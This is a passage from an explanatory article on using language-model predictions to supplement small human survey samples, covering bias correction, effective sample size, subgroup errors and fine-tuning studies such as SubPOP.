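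*Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) specifies that the researcher must also produce both sets of predictions in the same way. Changing the prompt between the two would change the error. The model must not have learned from the interviewed people's answers, or it will predict those answers better than everybody else's and the rectifier will be too small.

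Even when all of this holds, the corrected estimate will hide any prejudice that people hide from the interviewer.

### How many people the predictions are worth

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions of the study. The estimate from any one sample of 100 can still be wrong by chance, which Hullman and colleagues say researchers often overlook. The likely size of that error depends on how well the model predicts individual answers.

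If it predicts them badly, the full correction can be less precise than the human answers alone, because it adds the noise in the predictions. Most recent versions therefore give the simulation a weight, *λ*:

estimate = *ȳ* + *λ*(*f̄*ₛ − *f̄*ₕ).

Here *ȳ* is the average human answer, *f̄*ₛ is the average prediction for the simulated people and *f̄*ₕ is the average prediction for the people interviewed. Setting *λ* = 1 gives the full correction, while *λ* = 0 leaves only the average human answer. Researchers use the human sample to estimate which *λ* gives the least variance. In large samples, the result is at least as precise as the human answers alone.

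Broska, Howes and van Loon (2025), in *The Mixed Subjects Design*, express the benefit as an effective sample size, the number of human participants who would give an equally precise estimate without any predictions. For an average, with the best choice of *λ*, it is

*n*ₑ = *n* / (1 − *ρ*² *N* / (*N* + *n*)),

where *ρ* is the correlation between predictions and answers across people. With an almost unlimited supply of predictions, this gives:

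| Correlation | 100 people are worth | 20 people are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 | 21 |
| 0.3 | 110 | 22 |
| 0.5 | 133 | 27 |
| 0.7 | 196 | 39 |

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives an equivalent rule of thumb, that the predictions reduce the number of people needed by a fraction of about *ρ*². A correlation of 0.2 is realistic for new questions, since Peng and colleagues' twins reached about that. At that correlation, a perfect correction would add the equivalent of 4 people to a sample of 100.

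Broska and colleagues did somewhat better. They added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, which raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, according to Hullman and colleagues. By the formula, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35. At that correlation, even infinitely many predictions would have raised the effective sample size only to about 11,400.

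A better model would help, but only up to the limit set by people's own inconsistency.

### One correction for two groups

In the invented example of a simulation whose errors cancel, group A makes up 80% of the population and group B makes up 20%. The simulated total is 1 point too low, so a very large human sample would give a rectifier of +1. Adding it to every simulated figure has this effect:

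| | Real support | Simulated | Corrected | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 55% | 56% | +5 | +6 |
| Group B | 70% | 45% | 46% | −25 | −24 |
| Everyone | 54% | 53% | 54% | −1 | 0 |

The correction makes the topline exactly right, but it makes the estimate for group A slightly worse and leaves the estimate for group B off by 24 points. In general, a shared correction helps a group only if it runs in the opposite direction to that group's error and is less than twice its size. It also does not change the estimated gap between groups. Here, the simulation still puts A 10 points ahead of B, when B is really 20 points ahead.

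With only 100 human answers, if the model predicts 55% for every member of A and 45% for every member of B, the standard error of the rectifier is about 5 points, so a researcher could easily get −4 or +6 instead of +1. The corrected topline would be unbiased but would typically miss by about 4 points, while the uncorrected one missed by 1. It would also be slightly less precise than the 100 answers alone, because the model has the groups in the wrong order.

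Correcting each group separately gives an imprecise estimate for B, because a random sample of 100 people contains only about 20 of its members. The standard error is then about 10 points, which is usually small enough to show that 45% is too low, but not to show whether the right figure is 55% or 85%. The simulation doesn't improve this estimate, because it predicts 45% for everyone in B. The corrected estimate is 45% plus the difference between the human average and 45%, which equals the human average. Predictions help within a group only if they distinguish its members from one another, and flattened simulations do this badly.

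Even the margin of error may be unreliable. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* found that its formulas differed noticeably from simulated results with fewer than 20 human answers. A random sample of 100 would include fewer than 20 members of B almost half the time.

The group that a model simulates worst may also have the least human data for correcting the simulation, because small groups tend to be scarce in both training text and general surveys.

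Hullman and colleagues describe another approach, in which the researcher models the error as a function of people's traits and subtracts the predicted error from each simulated answer. With only two groups, this amounts to correcting each separately. With many groups, data from one group can help correct another. Survey statisticians do something similar in small-area estimation, which *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* also draws on. Sharing data between groups works if their errors are similar, but it would make the corrections worse in this example, where A's error is +5 and B's is −25.

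Researchers who mainly want to compare groups can correct the estimated gap between them directly. This is useful because even an accurate model can bias a comparison if its errors depend on group membership. Hullman and colleagues cite an experiment by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90% accurate. A regression on those labels had a bias of roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. But correcting the gap also requires enough human data. With 80 members of A and 20 of B, the standard error of the gap is nearly 12 points, so the result would often be inconclusive even though the real difference is 20 points.

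### A test on diet and politics

Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tried the correction on three real questions. One came from a US health survey in which about 8,500 people listed everything they had eaten in a day, and the target was their average energy intake, 1,766 kilocalories. The other two came from Pew's American Trends Panel, which asked people whether their standard of living was better than their parents' had been, and how well Supreme Court justices keep their own politics out of major decisions.

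The researchers had GPT-4o mini and three small open models answer in four ways. Two used prompts, one with demographic facts alone and the other with a personality sketch that another model had written from the person's earlier answers. The other two used fine-tuning, one on earlier rounds of the same survey and the other on SubPOP, a large collection of opinion data. Each correction used 100 human answers. The table shows the average error across the three questions, as a percentage of the true value.

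| How the model answered | No correction | Full correction | Weighted correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with demographics | 55.6% | 11.1% | 4.3% |
| Prompt with personality sketch | 50.8% | 9.3% | 5.4% |
| Fine-tuned on the same survey | 34.7% | 7.3% | 2.8% |
| Fine-tuned on SubPOP | 86.2% | 19.1% | 3.5% |

Without correction, all four did worse on average than a baseline with no language model, which was off by 24%. For diet, the baseline was what people had eaten the day before, and for the Pew questions it was random answers. The weighted correction cut the errors to about 5% or less.

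Nearly all of that accuracy came from the 100 people's answers. The method gave the models' predictions little weight, on average about 0.15 for diet, 0.3 for living standards and 0.05 for the Supreme Court. The gain in effective sample size averaged 7% for the best method and peaked at 14%, for the personality sketches on the diet question. A 7% gain shrinks the margin of error by only about 3%, so the average of the 100 human answers would have been almost as accurate without simulation. The full correction, which takes the predictions at face value, was less precise than the human answers alone. On average it did no better than 57 to 68 human answers would have.

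The diet data also show why individuals are hard to predict. Among white women aged 66 to 70 who weighed 60 to 70 kilograms and followed no special diet, daily intake ranged from about 500 to 2,500 kilocalories. The prompts gave the models almost no information to tell these women apart.

Krsteski and colleagues then looked at subgroups. They took a model fine-tuned on the diet survey and shifted everybody's simulated intake so that the overall average matched the corrected estimate. These are the errors for each group:

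| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Men | 13.9% | 8.7% |
| Non-Hispanic White | 7.9% | 4.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 5.8% | 3.5% |
| Mexican American | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Household income $35,000–$44,999 | 8.3% | 4.3% |
| Household income $100,000 and over | 8.3% | 5.5% |

The estimates improved for six of the seven groups, a better result than the invented example might suggest. The model seems to have erred in the same direction for most groups, so one shift helped them all. But the error for women, who are about half the population, grew by more than half.

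The errors for women and men are now closer in size, so an audit that compared only the sizes would find the simulation fairer. But if the errors are in opposite directions, as seems likely from the figures, the simulated difference between women and men is off by exactly as much as before. The table gives no margins of error, so some of the smaller changes may be due to chance. Krsteski and colleagues warn that sparse or unrepresentative human data could pull the results for minorities towards the majority's pattern, and call for corrections that take subgroups into account.

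Another limitation is that the correction changes only the estimate, so simulated people in a debate would still respond to one another's uncorrected answers. To improve the answers themselves, the researcher has to change the prompt or the model.

### Fine-tuning on a small pilot

Researchers can also fine-tune the model on human answers, but they can't reuse those answers for the correction. If the model has memorised the answers of the people interviewed, its predictions for them are perfect, the rectifier is zero, and the correction does nothing. Krsteski and colleagues therefore tried different ways of dividing 1,000 human answers on diet between the two. The error was smallest when they used 200 for fine-tuning and 800 for the correction. Using more of the answers for fine-tuning made the estimate more efficient, but also more biased and less predictable.

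Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, used far less human data. They took a survey in which 1,466 South Koreans had rated 18 false and 18 true claims about COVID-19 in May 2020, and pretended to have the answers of only 74 of them. They tried to recover the rest with prompts, with prompts plus a correction, and by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen3 8B. The table shows average ratings from the prompts, on a scale from 1 ("not accurate at all") to 4 ("very accurate"). The real averages were 2.04 for the false claims and 3.13 for the true ones.

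| Prompt | False claims, raw | Corrected | True claims, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, all claims at once | 1.77 | 2.12 | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| No examples, one claim at a time | 2.01 | 2.12 | 2.98 | 3.08 |
| Five people as examples, all at once | 2.06 | 2.11 | 3.28 | 3.09 |
| Five people as examples, one at a time | 2.02 | 2.11 | 3.13 | 3.07 |

The correction improved the four estimates where the model had been far off and worsened the four where it had been nearly right, because there it replaced a small error with the larger chance error of a small sample. The corrected figures are also nearly identical, whatever the model had predicted, as they would be if the correction had discarded most of the simulation and returned roughly the average of the 74 people.

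The best version of the fine-tuned model matched the spread of people's answers more closely than any prompt did. It also reproduced fairly well how 12 traits, such as age and trust in intuition, relate to people's ability to tell true claims from false ones. On a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.85.

That score varied widely between groups. It was 0.89 for men, 0.77 for women, 0.69 for people aged 55 to 69, and 0.40 for conservatives. Conservatives made up about 15% of the sample, so a pilot of 74 would include about 11. The researchers call the gaps suggestive, since the confidence interval for conservatives runs from 0 to 0.65. Some of the shortfall may also come from noise in the real answers of a small group. Choi and colleagues broke down the results by group only for the fine-tuned model, so they don't show whether fine-tuning narrowed or widened the gaps.

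*Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2025) does compare simulations before and after correction. It used an unpublished dataset, so GPT-4.1 could not have memorised the answers. In the original experiment, 929 Americans played attackers. They estimated how likely a defender was to have protected each of two targets, then chose which to attack, if either.

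Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 gave only 19 different sets of estimates in 929 simulations, compared with 340 among people. It also nearly always attacked the target it had just rated as most likely to be protected. After fine-tuning on data from about 30 people, it gave 374 different sets, and the distance between simulated and real estimates fell by at least half for every ethnic group.

The simulated answers for White participants were still the closest to the real ones, even when the researchers drew the fine-tuning sample as evenly as possible from every ethnic group. Better balance didn't reliably make the answers for minorities more accurate, so having too few of them in the sample can't be the whole explanation. None of the fine-tuned models reproduced the regression results of the original study. Wang, Hunt and colleagues conclude that such models are useful for designing and testing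 a survey but not for replacing its participants.

### Fine-tuning on thousands of questions

A model trained on a much larger collection of human answers might learn about groups in general, and so be able to answer questions that nobody has asked yet. This would be valuable because the statistical correction requires human answers to the specific question being studied.

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, built a dataset called SubPOP for this purpose. Its training set covers 3,229 questions from Pew's panel and gives the share of each of 22 groups that chose each answer. They trained four open models from 2023 and 2024 to match these shares, then tested them on other questions. They measured the gap between predicted and real answers by Wasserstein distance, where lower is better. On this scale, treating every option as equally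 likely scores 0.178, and a resample of the real respondents scores 0.031. The best model, Llama 3 70B, improved from 0.138 to 0.094, which is still well above the resampling score.

Detailed results for the smaller Llama 2 7B show which groups gained. The "floor" is the score of a resample of real respondents. It is higher for small groups because their survey results are noisier.

| Group | In training data | Before | After | Floor | Share of the excess removed |
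|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | Yes | 0.196 | 0.105 | 0.019 | 52% |
| Democrats | Yes | 0.172 | 0.099 | 0.016 | 47% |
| Less than high school | Yes | 0.161 | 0.101 | 0.043 | 51% |
| Aged 65 and over | No | 0.195 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 44% |
| Buddhists | No | 0.207 | 0.149 | 0.063 | 41% |
| Orthodox Christians | No | 0.221 | 0.180 | 0.083 | 30% |
| Race recorded as "other" | No | 0.180 | 0.144 | 0.050 | 28% |

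Gaps narrowed between the groups in the training data. The difference between Republicans and Democrats fell from 0.024 to 0.006. All 22 groups improved by a similar proportion, between 38% and 54%, perhaps because the researchers gave each group the same number of training examples. Many groups outside the training data, such as older people, improved about as much, but two of the smallest, Orthodox Christians and people of "other" race, improved the least of all the groups listed.

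The model also learned to respond to the label in its prompt. Before training, naming one level of education instead of another did not bring its answers closer to those of people at that level. After training, it did, even for levels absent from the training data. So the improvement was more than a general shift towards what Americans think.

Other results are less encouraging. When Krsteski and colleagues used models fine-tuned on SubPOP without any correction, the estimates of energy intake were off by 181%, which is understandable because the models were trained on opinions. The models also did no better than a simple demographic prompt on the two Pew questions, with errors of 45% and 33%, compared with 48% and 31% for the prompt. The fine-tuning and prompting figures cover slightly different sets of models, and Krsteski and colleagues drew answers at a temperature of 0.7, whereas Suh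 and colleagues read the probabilities directly, so the two studies' results don't contradict each other outright. They do suggest that the benefit of fine-tuning depends on how a researcher uses the model.

In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments. On experiments outside its training data, their best model matched the distribution of human answers 26% better than before fine-tuning. Their measure of bias between demographic groups fell by 10.6%. The two percentages measure different things, but the overall match to human answers seems to have improved more than the bias between groups did.

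*AlignSurvey* (2025) reports more success. GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek-R1 all predicted people over 75, rural residents and people on low incomes less accurately than others, and the paper's fine-tuned models notably narrowed these gaps.

Fine-tuning on surveys can therefore narrow gaps between groups, which a single correction to the topline cannot do. Skobelev and colleagues found that it can also restore lost variety. The gains are most dependable for groups that the training surveys cover well. Adding more data of the same kind would improve results only slowly. Suh and colleagues got about three-quarters of the improvement from a quarter of their data, and they estimate that one of their models would need 25 times as much data to reach a distance of 0.07.

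### Using the human answers alone

Hullman and colleagues ask whether a researcher who has collected enough human answers to estimate the model's error still needs the model. Often the researcher doesn't, because the human average is simple to explain and doesn't depend on a prompt or on a model that the developer may withdraw.

In van Loon and Kanopka's worked example, a human answer costs $5, a prediction costs 1 cent, and the budget is $5,000. With invented data in which predictions correlate strongly with answers, the best mix of people and predictions is as precise as nearly twice as many people. The advantage almost vanishes at a correlation of 0.2. By the formula above, 950 people and 24,000 predictions would then be as precise as 988 people alone, fewer than the 1,000 the budget could cover without predictions. A better split, with 988 people and 5,000 predictions, would be as precise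 as 1,022 people.

A gain of 2% rarely justifies the trouble. Adding model predictions makes more sense when human answers cost far more than $5, as in some medical research, or when the predictions are accurate. Hullman and colleagues note that predictions tend to help more with labelling texts and images, where people largely agree on the answer. A researcher who already has a large human sample can add predictions at little risk, as long as the method can give them a weight near zero.

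For small groups, it usually makes more sense to change whom the researcher interviews. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* proposes predicting which questions will be hardest to correct and dividing the human sample accordingly. The same reasoning applies to groups. If the researcher in the two-group example interviewed 50 members of each group instead of 80 and 20, the standard error for B would fall from 10.2 to 6.5 points. After weighting the groups back to their true sizes, the standard error of the topline would rise only from 5.0 to 5.8 points. The change would add no cost if members of B are as easy to recruit as everyone else.
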